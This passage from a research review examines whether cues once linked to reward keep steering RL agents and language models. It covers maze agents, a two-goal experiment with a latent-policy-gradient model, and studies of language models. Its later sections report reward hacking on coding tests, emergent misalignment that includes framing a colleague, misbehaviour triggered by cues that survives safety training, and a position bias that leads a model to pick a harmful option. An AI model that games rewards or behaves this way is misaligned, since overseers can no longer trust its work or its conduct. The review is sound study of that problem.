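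If the agent were seeking only cheese, its choices should not depend on how far the cheese was from the corner. Nor should they depend on the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, because the length of the path is what delays the reward. The effect of straight-line distance is less certain, because it is closely related to path length and leaving either out hardly made the predictions worse. But the overall pattern suggests that cheese and position both influenced the agent, and that the layout of the maze affected which influence was stronger.

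To find where the network represented the cheese, the researchers examined a layer about halfway through it. This layer has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. These channels are patterns the network has learned, unlike the red, green and blue channels of its input. The researchers moved the cheese and found 11 channels whose activity moved with it.

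A channel can follow the cheese without affecting the agent's route, so the researchers replaced the activity in these 11 channels with activity recorded in other mazes. If the channels matter because they carry the position of the cheese, replacements from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change little. Across 200 mazes, these replacements changed the agent's most likely action at the fork in 11% of cases, compared with 40% when the replacements came from mazes with the cheese somewhere else.

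Another version of the test gave weaker results. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, replacing the 11 channels changed the action probabilities by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place and by 1.26% when its place was random. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%. The cheese's location mattered only for the selected channels, but they apparently carried other information too. Averaging over every square probably hides part of the effect, since on most squares the agent's best move doesn't depend on where the cheese is.

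Mini and colleagues then tried to redirect the agent by hand. They set one number in one channel, out of 32,768 in the layer, to a high value at the position they wanted the agent to visit. It often went there and ignored the real cheese. To measure this more widely, they removed the cheese and calculated

P = (π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(a_t | s_t))^(1/t)

which is the average probability, per step, of taking the direct route to a chosen square t steps away. In 13-by-13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are not success rates. At 0.647 per step, the agent would follow a ten-step route without a single deviation only about 1% of the time. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

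The agent's tendency to head for the old corner, at the top right, limited what the edits could do. It was harder to steer the agent to squares far from the route to that corner. When the researchers inserted activity from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right instead.

The researchers could also weaken the cheese's influence and strengthen the corner's. They recorded the layer's activity in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference while the agent was running. This made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, and it often behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding a similar difference for an open path to the top right made the agent more likely to go there. However, adding the cheese difference did not make it more likely to seek the cheese, and subtracting the corner difference did not make it less likely to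 head for the corner. Making the two effective edits together produced both changes, which suggests that the cheese and the corner influenced the agent through at least partly separate mechanisms.

This is stronger evidence than a saliency map, which might highlight the cheese even if the agent then went elsewhere. Mini and colleagues predicted where the agent would go if a particular channel represented the cheese, changed that channel, and checked. The prediction failed for some squares. One weakness of their method is that an edit can push a network into a state it would never reach by itself. They chose the size of the single-channel edit by trying different values in one maze. The replacement test is less open to this objection because it used activity from real mazes.

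A comparison between networks shows why the corner had any influence, which these edits do not. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks, with the cheese confined to a corner region that ranged from one square to 15 by 15. Agents trained with the two smallest regions did not pursue cheese outside the top-right block. Those trained with larger regions were more likely to find cheese wherever it was, although position kept some influence until the region was quite large. The networks had the same design and the cheese looked the same, so feature strength can't explain the difference. The networks differed in how precisely position had predicted reward during training. This supports acquisition, and the agents' detours to an empty corner support steering. The agents had stopped learning before the test, so their behaviour provides little evidence about persistence.

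### Does reward itself become the goal?

These agents were rewarded for neither the corner nor the colour yellow. Alexander Turner, who supervised the cheese study, had argued a year earlier that this kind of mismatch should not be surprising. His *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) objects to the assumption that an agent trained on reward will come to pursue reward itself. By "reward optimizer" Turner means an agent that would reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward, such as the pleasure of pizza without the pizza.

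The argument is that rewarding a robot for putting rubbish in a bin strengthens whatever led it to recognise rubbish and pick it up. Early in training, the robot has no thoughts about the reward signal for the reward to strengthen. If it later works out that pressing a button would produce the signal, its existing motives give it no reason to press the button, because they concern rubbish.

Turner argues that selecting agents for earning reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution likewise selected people for spreading their genes, but most people care more directly about other things.

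Turner has since narrowed the argument. The essay originally claimed that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, but four months later Turner added a correction that this isn't true in general of the training methods it discussed. Turner later added a note limiting the essay to methods such as PPO, which was used to train the maze agents. Turner also accepts that some people value reward for its own sake and expects capable agents to do so to some extent, though not as their main motive.

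The main reply is that an agent can do better in training by seeking reward than by caring only about the task. Reward is rarely a perfect measure of what designers want, so an agent that seeks it will earn points in unintended ways that the other agent will miss, and further training should favour the reward-seeker. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) adds that reward-seeking helps in unfamiliar training tasks, for which an agent hasn't yet developed a more specific habit. But the essay accepts that other motives can earn equally high reward, including a mixture of narrow ones that each apply in certain situations. The motives that training produces then depend partly on which are simpler or were already present. In a review posted with Turner's essay, Olli Järviniemi similarly says that agents may well turn out to pursue reward, but that this isn't true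 by definition.

The maze results can't settle this dispute, because the agents had no way to get the reward without reaching the goal. The results fit Turner's more modest point that reward can strengthen a response to whatever happens to accompany it. As in CoinRun, though, that point alone isn't enough to predict which response an agent will learn.

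## Agents trained on two goals in turn keep valuing the first

Almost every agent described so far had stopped learning by the time researchers changed its environment, so its old tendencies could not fade. A maze experiment published in May 2026 comes closest to a proper test of whether such tendencies persist. Brown and Young trained agents to reach one kind of object, then another, and afterwards compared their choices with those of agents that had started with a different object.

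### Twelve goals and 276 choices

Each maze was an eight-by-eight grid in which every square had a 20% chance of being a wall. The agent and its goal started in random places, so position did not predict reward. The goal was a cross, plus, diamond or ring in black, red or blue. Reaching any of these 12 possible goals earned the same reward.

Some agents trained on a single goal and others on two goals in turn, with 3 million steps per stage. The second stage started from the parameters learned in the first. Some mazes also contained a distractor, a second object that earned no reward. All the agents trained with PPO and used the same network architecture, with 4.8 million parameters.

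Brown and Young then gave 298 agents a choice between two objects. They added a colour and two shapes that no agent had encountered in training, for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. For every agent and every pair, they recorded how often the agent reached each object and how often it reached neither.

They summarised these choices with Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players:

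P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

V_A and V_B are the scores of the two objects. If one object leads by 400 points, the agent is ten times as likely to choose it as the other. Reaching neither object counts as a third option with a score of zero, so a negative score means that the agent would reach nothing more often than it would reach that object.

One score per object can describe an agent only if its choices are consistent. If it preferred rings to crosses, crosses to diamonds and diamonds to rings, no set of scores would fit. Brown and Young tested this by calculating scores from three-quarters of the pairs and using them to predict choices in the rest. When near-ties were left out, the predictions were right 89.7% of the time. The agents were therefore predictable enough to have goals by the looser standard Koch and colleagues applied to CoinRun.

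### What survives the second stage

An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses learned to value crosses but kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. An agent trained only on red crosses did not have these strong preferences.

One agent's result could be due to chance, so Brown and Young looked for the same pattern in all the two-stage agents trained without distractors. For each feature that appeared only in the first goal, they compared agents whose training differed only in that feature. For example, they could measure the lasting effect of blue by comparing agents trained on "blue diamond, then red cross" with agents trained on "black diamond, then red cross". At the end of training, agents whose first goal included the feature valued it much more than the others did, whether or not their two goals shared another feature.

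This is better evidence of persistence than any of the earlier agent experiments. Both groups had the same kind of network, so blue was equally easy for them to learn, and feature strength can't explain the difference. The agents also kept learning through a second stage. Since one network produces all of an agent's choices, learning to reach red crosses could have overwritten its response to blue. Neural networks often lose old abilities this way (catastrophic forgetting).

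The first stage also affected what agents learned in the second. If the two goals shared a feature, agents ended up valuing it more than if only the second goal had it, and they valued the second goal's other feature much less. For example, an agent that learned to reach another red shape before training on red crosses came to value red more, and crosses far less, than an agent trained only on red crosses.

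The order of the goals mattered when the goals overlapped. Agents often valued a cross much less if it belonged to the second goal than if it belonged to the first. When the goals had nothing in common, their order made little difference.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young explain these results with a model they call latent policy gradients. It tracks ten numbers through training, as many as there are colours and shapes, rather than the agent's 4.8 million parameters. The model adjusts these numbers to increase reward, as if they were the whole agent.

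It first gives an object a value:

v = φ · S w

φ is a list of ten entries, with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the others. The list w holds the ten numbers that change during training. S, the saliency matrix, determines how fast the agent comes to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects the value of another.

The model then turns the value into a probability that the agent will reach the object when there is nothing else in the maze:

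π = e^v / (1 + e^v)

Training raises the quantity

J = π + τ · h(π)

where h(π) is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when π is one half. The first term represents reward. The second stops the agent from becoming completely certain, and τ controls its influence. The model raises J by changing w in the direction of the gradient:

∇J = (1 − τv) · π(1 − π) · Sᵀφ

The last factor, Sᵀφ, determines which entries of w change. If S has no entries linking different features, only the goal's own features gain value. The first factor shrinks as the goal's value rises and reaches zero when v = 1/τ, so learning stops there. Solving for that point gives the result of a complete stage:

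w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − v_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] · Sᵀφ

Here v_old is the goal's value before the stage, so the bracket contains the shortfall between that value and the target, 1/τ. The goal's features share this shortfall. The step is a projection, because it moves w to the nearest point where the goal has the target value. The next stage starts from the new w.

In a simple case, the target is 2, all weights start at zero and S is the identity matrix, which means that all features are equally strong and none affects another. An agent that first trains on a blue diamond values it at 0, which is 2 short of the target, so the weights for blue and diamond rise by 1 each. If the agent then trains on a red cross, which it also values at 0, the weights for red and cross rise by 1 each. Blue and diamond keep their weights because neither is part of the new goal.

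If the second goal is a blue cross instead, the agent already gives it a value of 1 because it is blue. Blue and cross share the remaining 1 equally, so blue rises to 1.5 and cross reaches 0.5. An agent trained only on the blue cross would have given cross a value of 1.

| Training | Blue | Diamond | Red | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
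| Blue diamond, then blue cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blue cross, then blue diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue diamond and blue cross together | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |

The example reproduces persistence, the strengthening of repeated features, the suppression of new ones and the effect of order. The shared shortfall is the same idea as the shared error in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, and the suppression of new features corresponds to blocking. Features with unequal entries in S produce overshadowing. For example, if the entry were 2 for cross and 1 for blue, training on a blue cross would give cross a value of 1.6 and blue only 0.4.

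After training on a blue diamond and then a blue cross, the agent in the example values the old goal at 2.5 and the new one at 2, because the second stage raised the value of blue without lowering the value of diamond. The model predicts that an agent that met both objects would go to the old goal 59% of the time and the new one 36%. With the values of S, τ and the starting weights that Brown and Young estimated from their agents, it predicts 54% and 37%. For a blue diamond followed by a red cross, the fitted model predicts 38% for the old goal and 50% for the new. An agent that has learned its current task could therefore still leave it fairly often for the previous one.

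### Order matters less than history

The full model has 57 adjustable numbers, which Brown and Young fitted to the choices of all the agents together. They then compared it with simpler versions. The loss in this table measures how far the predicted probabilities were from the agents' actual choices, with zero for a perfect match:

| Model | Loss for all agents | Loss for two-stage agents, after fitting to one-stage agents | Preferred object predicted correctly |
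|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.1513 | 0.1851 | 87.7% |
| Ignores the order of the goals | 0.1534 | 0.2018 | 87.1% |
| No effects of one feature on another | 0.1765 | 0.2069 | 84.2% |
| Counts only the last goal | 0.2041 | 0.2644 | 77.3% |
| Gives all three outcomes equal chances | 0.3679 | 0.3776 | None |

The percentages leave out near-ties. The full model's figure falls to 79.0% if the choices are rescaled to exclude runs in which the agent reached neither object, so part of its success comes from predicting whether agents will reach either object.

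Giving every agent its own value for each feature could not have brought Brown and Young's loss below 0.1247. Their full model uses far fewer parameters and closes about 89% of the gap between the loss from predicting equal chances and that limit. It also predicts two-stage agents reasonably well after being fitted only to agents with one goal, so it does more than summarise the patterns it was meant to explain.

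The model that counts only the last goal does much worse than the others, which supports the claim that agents keep valuing the first goal. But a model that includes both goals and ignores their order does almost as well as the full model. This weakens only the evidence that the first goal has a special influence because it came first.

The worked example suggests why order adds so little. If two goals have nothing in common, learning them in turn gives the same values as learning them together. When they overlap, the values differ by at most a third of a point. The average also includes agents with a single goal, for which order can't matter. Order makes more difference in the harder test, where the models had to predict two-stage agents from one-stage ones. But Brown and Young conclude that it accounts for a fairly small part of the variation and that their model may not capture it fully.

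### When the old goal reappears

In the model, blue keeps its value because red crosses are the only objects in the maze during the second stage, so the agent never has the chance to go to something blue and find that it earns nothing. The estimated effects between features change blue's value only slightly. Training on a red cross lowers the fitted value of a blue diamond from about 1.4 to 1.2.

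Persistence of this kind resembles the months that Anderson and Yantis's participants spent away from the laboratory. Extinction requires the old feature to reappear without its reward, which is what happens when it belongs to a distractor. With a distractor in the maze, the direction of learning becomes

(1 − π_g) · Sᵀφ_g − π_d · Sᵀφ_d

where g stands for the goal, d for the distractor, and each π is the probability that the agent will choose that object. The first part raises the value of the goal's features and the second lowers the value of the distractor's. The more the distractor tempts the agent, the faster its features lose value.

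Suppose the agent that values blue and diamond at 1 each now trains on red crosses in mazes that also contain blue diamonds. At first, it goes to the blue diamond 79% of the time and the red cross 11%. If training continues until the values settle, blue and diamond fall from 1 to about 0.03 each, while red and cross rise to about 1.36.

Human capture often survives this kind of experience, as it did when Garre-Frutos and colleagues stopped awarding points. The comparison isn't exact, because their participants could no longer earn points at all, whereas the maze agent could earn a reward by choosing the other object. Under the simplest policy-gradient rule, an episode with no reward leaves the policy unchanged, because the return that multiplies the update is zero. PPO compares the reward with its critic's estimate, so it would weaken the old response for as long as the critic still predicted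 a reward.

Le and colleagues' experiments with fruit are a closer match, because people lost a reward they could have earned by looking at the wrong thing. The bias reversed when the fruits swapped values and people saw what they won, as the maze model would predict. But it persisted when both fruits became worth the same, whereas the model would lower the value of the more tempting colour faster until the difference had largely gone.

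Brown and Young's distractor data support the equation only indirectly. A version of the model fitted to agents without distractors had a loss of 0.1535 when it predicted agents with them, close to its loss of 0.1513 for all agents. The model that counts only the last goal had a somewhat lower loss for agents with distractors (0.1900) than for all agents (0.2041). This would be expected if distractors had erased some of the older values, but many of these agents had trained in only one stage and had no older values to erase.

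A more direct check would compare agents whose second-stage distractor had the features of their first goal with agents whose distractor had other features. Brown and Young excluded all agents trained with distractors from their analysis of persistence, so it can't provide this comparison. The claim that maze agents unlearn old preferences more readily than people is therefore mainly a prediction of the model.

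### Why do new features lose out?

Brown and Young connect their results to several known problems in training neural networks. One is gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which showed that a frequent feature can hinder a network from learning a rarer one. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a more general account. A network that classifies examples learns mostly from those it gets wrong or is unsure about. Once a quickly learned feature lets it classify those examples confidently, it learns little more from them and never picks up the features that take longer to learn.

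The theory behind this can be written for two features as

dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

where s₁ is the strength of the stronger feature and z₂* is the network's final response to the weaker one. Making the first feature stronger thus reduces what the network learns about the second. The proof assumes a simplified network and features whose learning is linked.

In one experiment, a network had to sort handwritten digits into low and high. Colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of training examples, while the digit's shape could predict at most 75% of the labels because the researchers had deliberately mislabelled a quarter of them. In the test, colour matched the label only 10% of the time, and the network's accuracy was 23.7%. The researchers then trained a second network with a penalty on large outputs. The penalty stops a network from becoming so confident in one feature that it no longer learns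 from the others. The second network's accuracy on the same test was 68.4%, and it had learned the shapes as well as the colours.

This explanation fits the suppression of new features well. An agent that already pursues blue objects can reach blue crosses without learning anything about crosses. Brown and Young's training curves support this explanation. When the goal changed, most of the agents they plotted lost reward and quickly recovered, but some lost none because the new goal had a feature they already pursued. The factor (1 − τv) in latent policy gradients has the same effect, since a goal that is already valuable produces less learning. However, the digit experiment is an analogy rather than a direct test of agents with two goals, because its features were learned at the same time from labelled examples.

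Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) describe a different problem in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They define primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experiences in a way that damages later learning. They collected 100 data points from a simulated four-legged robot and updated its network on them 100,000 times before resuming normal training. Almost a million further steps of experience did not undo the damage.

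The robot's experience wasn't the problem. In another test, an agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly, but a new agent that started with the first agent's stored data learned quickly. Periodically resetting part or all of the network while keeping the stored data also helped, and raised one algorithm's typical score on a set of 26 Atari games from 0.380 to 0.478.

Primacy bias poorly explains why the maze agents kept valuing their first goal. Nikishin and colleagues' agents kept their first experiences in a replay buffer and could learn from them repeatedly. The maze agents were trained with PPO, which learns from recent experience and then discards it, so in the second stage they were no longer training on data from the first. They also learned their second goal, whereas the overtrained robot never learned to run properly.

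Resetting could still help locate the old preferences. If researchers reset the action-selecting layer between the two stages and the agent still favoured blue after the second, the earlier layers must have carried over some of that preference.

### Have the agents become worse at learning?

A network that has partly lost its ability to learn might keep its old preferences and form only weak new ones. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) found that an ant-like robot learning to walk with PPO severely lost this ability. When the friction between its feet and the floor changed every 2 million steps, the robot did well until the first change and then got worse with each new level of friction. When the friction stayed constant, its performance still collapsed after improving for about 3 million steps, and by 20 million steps it was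 failing in every episode.

Most units in the robot's network had become inactive, and its weights had kept growing. Researchers disagree about which changes matter most. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, reports that explanations have shifted from early overfitting to measurable causes such as inactive units and growing weights. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes how growing weights could do harm by reducing the effect of each learning step.

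Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied PPO in settings closer to Brown and Young's, including CoinRun and a small grid world. In the grid world, the agent collected blue jewels and avoided red ones. Each round, they replaced its 100 mazes with 100 new ones of the same kind. Over ten rounds, its performance declined compared with an agent whose network they reset each round. The task and the rewards hadn't changed, so the decline can't have come from old preferences that no longer suited the task.

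The performance of Dohare and colleagues' ant began to fall after about as many steps as one of Brown and Young's stages, so the maze agents' training was long enough for some loss of plasticity to occur. But the agents faced only one change of goal, and most of those whose reward fell recovered quickly. Other studies test for loss of plasticity over much longer periods. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026), for example, follows PPO agents for 1.2 billion steps.

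The pattern of suppression is stronger evidence against a general loss of plasticity. That loss should make crosses harder to learn after any first goal, whether the agent started with a blue diamond or a black one. But agents valued crosses much less when the two goals shared a colour than when they shared nothing, although both groups had trained for equally long. Gradient starvation predicts this difference. A general loss of plasticity could still have somewhat weakened the new values of both groups. Researchers could test this by comparing how quickly two-stage agents learn their second goal with how quickly new agents learn it.

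An agent can go on valuing blue diamonds after training on red crosses without any of these problems. In latent policy gradients, it does so because the second stage of training gives it no reason to stop. Similarly, a person who never goes back to the street with the orange awning has no reason to stop liking orange awnings.

### Equal rewards for every goal

Every goal earned the same reward, so an agent that had earned rewards from blue objects had also practised reaching them many times. The debate over selection history in people concerns the same confound. It differs slightly here, because an agent that learns only from reward wouldn't have practised reaching blue objects if they had earned nothing. But the amount of reward could still have an effect separate from the number of visits.

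Researchers could test this by giving some goals larger rewards than others while keeping the number of visits equal. If the reward were R instead of 1, the same derivation would give a target value of R/τ, so a goal with twice the reward should end up with twice the value. If agents valued both goals equally, that would be evidence that a practised response persists regardless of the size of its reward.

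There was also only one agent for each training sequence. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents developed very different preferences when only the random seed changed, so the one agent that kept preferring blue diamonds is weak evidence on its own. The averages are more reliable because they combine many agents that had the same feature in different sequences. But all of these agents had the same type of network and learned by PPO in small mazes. Agents that learn from a replay buffer might retain more of their first goal.

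The experiment measured the agents' choices, not their attention. An agent that passes a cross to reach something blue may not have learned to detect crosses, or it may detect them but give them little value, as the CoinRun network seems to have done with coins. Changing the agents' internal activity, as Mini and colleagues did with the cheese, could distinguish these possibilities. It could also show whether an agent still detects blue diamonds after distractor training has stopped it from pursuing them.

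## Language models and the cues that went with reward

A large language model is trained in several stages, and only some of them use reward. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in a huge body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. What it learns in these two stages comes from exposure rather than reward. Preference tuning then makes the answers that judges preferred more likely than those they rejected, and reinforcement learning rewards the model's own answers, for instance when its code passes a set of tests.

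The mathematics of the two is closer than this suggests. The simple reinforcement-learning rule multiplies each update by the return, G. Supervised fine-tuning on an example answer y to a prompt x uses

θ ← θ + α · ∇ log π(y | x)

which is the same rule with G fixed at 1 and an answer that someone else chose. Both rules strengthen whatever in the prompt helped to produce the answer. A model that keeps responding to an old cue is therefore not, by itself, evidence for an effect of reward. For that, an experiment has to keep the exposure the same and change the reward.

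### Cheating on coding tests

The best-known study of rewarded misbehaviour in language models is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in 2025. They told a model about tricks for passing coding tests without solving the problems, either in its prompt or by training it on invented documents that described them. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the tricks earned reward. Models that learned to use the tricks also began to misbehave in unrelated tests.

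The researchers next gave these models safety training on prompts that resembled ordinary chats. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the misbehaviour disappeared in chat-like tests but continued in tests where the model had to carry out a task, with up to 70% of the original effect remaining in some of them. The models had been rewarded for the tricks during tasks, so this looks like a response that survives in the setting where it was once rewarded. But the safety training may not have covered that setting, much as the second stage of maze training gave agents no reason to stop valuing blue. Safety training on tasks as well as chats would help distinguish these explanations.

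MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that when they stated in the training prompt that the tricks were acceptable, the spread of misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%, although the tricks still earned reward. Reward therefore can't be the whole explanation, and what the model learned evidently also depended on what the rewarded behaviour meant in its context.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the study with four openly available models. The control models went through the same reinforcement learning with the tricks disabled. In one version, the models first trained on about 70,000 invented documents and got no hints in their prompts. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

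The Olmo models then gave misaligned responses, meaning harmful or deceptive ones, in 5.7% to 12.8% of cases, averaged over six tests. In the run that averaged 12.8%, the model framed a colleague 65% of the time in one test, which contributed 10.8 of the 12.8 points. The increase over the controls was clear for the larger Olmo model but less so for the smaller one, whose control had also begun to misbehave more. The documents alone had raised the misalignment scores of two of the four models before any reward.

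Earlier exposure to a behaviour can also determine whether a model produces it at all, and so whether reward can strengthen it. In *Countdown-Code*, a 2026 study of reward hacking, a model learned from example solutions, some of which involved cheating, and then went through reinforcement learning. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and ran the same reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero.

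### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour caused by narrow training. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original model gave none, and training on secure code had no similar effect. This result can't support an account based on reward history, because the model was only trained to imitate examples, without any reward.

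A better explanation may be that some solutions are easier for networks to learn than others. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that a general tendency to misbehave is a more stable and efficient solution for a network than misbehaving only on the training task. This explanation is closer to one based on feature strength than to one based on reward history.

Betley and colleagues also found more misbehaviour when a question's format resembled the training examples. Dubiński and colleagues followed up by testing models that seemed to behave well. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained poison and all other dishes were safe. In others, they mixed insecure code with harmless chats, trained on the chats after the code, or had the user ask for insecure code for teaching purposes. They then asked the models questions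 with and without a reminder of the harmful examples, such as a request to format the answer as a Python string.

| Model and training | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions about the sea or seafood |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
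| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

Most of these figures concern acquisition. In the recipe data, fish went with poison throughout training, so a model that misbehaves only around fish has learned an accurate rule about its examples. Only the fourth row tests persistence, and the effect there is small. Models trained on 90% insecure code had given misaligned answers 25% of the time with the same cue, so the later chats seem to have removed nearly all the misbehaviour. The remaining misbehaviour was still about ten times as common with the cue as without it, which is a good reason to include such cues in safety tests.

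All of this training was supervised. Dubiński and colleagues came closer to reinforcement learning by training GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for wrong answers. With that prompt present, the model later gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of unrelated questions, compared with 21.6% when it had been trained on another model's wrong answers. Cues may therefore matter less when a model learns from its own behaviour, as in reinforcement learning, although training other models on their own answers did not reliably reduce their misaligned answers.

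### Labels that predict the right answer

A cue can control a model almost completely without any reward. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned three models on multiple-choice questions with the text "(Reward: 5)" after the right option and "(Reward: 0)" after the others. The models learned to reproduce the right answers and received no actual reward. When the researchers moved the "(Reward: 5)" label to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. Models trained without labels chose it about 12% to 16% of the time.

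The models could still do the task, since they averaged 72% to 78% correct when there were no labels. A nonsense word, "Florp", had as much effect as "Reward", and telling two of the models to ignore the label made almost no difference. The label's reliability mattered much more. On another set of questions, a model followed a misplaced label 94.6% of the time if the label had always been right in training, but 5.3% if it had been right half the time. These results are closer to people's attention to foods that had predicted an allergic reaction than to their attention to colours that had earned money.

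Two studies used reinforcement learning and changed what a cue predicted. In *Of Chains and Gains* (2026), models learned to rate image quality while their prompts included an extra cue, such as a numerical hint. For some models the cue tracked people's ratings of the images, and for the controls it was unrelated to them. Before this training, the models already responded to some of the cues. Training with an unrelated cue largely removed the response, while training with a predictive cue strengthened it. When the researchers reversed the predictive cue, every model that had trained with it did worse than its control. The controls had also seen the cue in training, so exposure alone can't explain the difference.

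In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that could search the web or run Python code. It learned from 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems, and earned reward for correct answers. The factual questions carried an irrelevant tag that looked like a label from a web index. After training, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of easy maths problems that carried the tag and 0.9% of the same problems without it. An agent trained without the tag searched on 1.5% of the tagged problems and 0.1% of the untagged ones.

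This is good evidence for acquisition, and the needless searches are a mild form of steering. They did little harm because the agent could ignore what it found and still answer correctly. Adding a penalty for unnecessary searches to the training reward prevented almost all of them.

In separate runs, the researchers attached tags that suggested programming to the maths problems, but these tags did not make agents run code on factual questions. The agents had improved a great deal at factual questions during training but hardly at all at maths, so they may have had little success at maths to associate with the tags. The tags' meaning also mattered, since programming tags attached to factual questions instead increased needless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points. A language model starts reinforcement learning with associations from pretraining, which can make one cue much stronger than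 another before any reward is given.

### When option A stops being the answer

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) report an experiment that bears on all three claims. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on multiple-choice maths problems in which the right answer was always option A. They trained control models on the same problems with the options shuffled. As in CoinRun, the reward was correct on every problem, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem, as intended, or by simply choosing A.

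On new problems with shuffled options, one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right. Its control chose A 33% of the time and got 67% right. In about 29% of the small model's answers, the written reasoning reached the correct number but the model then chose the wrong option, so its errors were not simply due to a loss of maths ability. Larger Qwen models mostly did not develop the bias towards A, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model chose A 94% of the time.

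The researchers then trained the models for another 200 steps with the options shuffled. Only some models recovered almost fully on maths, and the bias was more persistent on other subjects. Two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of 50 general-knowledge questions, compared with 24% to 32% for the controls.

Mishra and colleagues also asked the models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. When killing was option A, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose it 84% of the time after the biased training and 70% after the extra training, compared with 4% for the control. The model never chose killing when it was option B, so its preference was for the position rather than for killing. The test used a single question, sampled 50 times per condition, so the drop from 84% to 70% could be due to chance. Most of the larger models hardly ever chose the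 harmful option.

The persistence may partly reflect the training method. GRPO, the algorithm that Mishra and colleagues used, compares several answers to the same question:

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s

Here r_i is the reward for one answer, r̄ is the average reward for the group and s is the standard deviation. An answer becomes more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. If every answer in the group is option A, they all earn the same reward for correctness, and the model learns nothing from that reward. If a model chooses A 99% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight will include another letter. Option A also remained correct on about a quarter of the shuffled problems, so it still earned some reward.

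More training might therefore have removed more of the bias. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied small models that had to abandon a learned expectation when new evidence contradicted it. The models failed to learn one of these switches with the original amount of training, but learned it with four to eight times as much.

The type of later training may also matter. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) finds that supervised training often suppresses an unwanted behaviour only shallowly, so it returns easily, whereas GRPO suppresses it more strongly.

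### Separating reward from practice

Mishra and colleagues' models earned reward for choosing A, but they also practised choosing A thousands of times, so the effects of reward and practice are hard to separate. The same problem arose with people who had searched for red and green circles. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) offers a way to avoid this, using a design from research on animals. Two copies of a small language model trained on the same answers in the same order and received the same number of rewards. One copy's rewards always followed a particular sequence of answers, while the other's were assigned to answers at random.

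Both copies then learned a new task. The first copy learned faster in all 16 pairs, gaining an average of 8.7 percentage points more over the early updates. The link between answer and reward therefore had an effect beyond that of practice. In an earlier experiment, where the copies chose their own answers, practice accounted for much of the benefit. Copies that only imitated the rewarded copies' answers gained 3.35 points more than copies with no reward training, while the rewarded copies gained 3.81 points more. Schulz measured how fast the models learned but didn't test whether they were still drawn to what had once earned reward.

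None of these studies trains a language model with two cues that appear equally often but bring different amounts of reward, then stops the rewards, continues training and measures how much each cue still influences the model. The literature is growing quickly and such an experiment may exist, but these studies do not test whether the amount of reward changes a cue's influence on a language model, or whether any such effect outlasts the reward.

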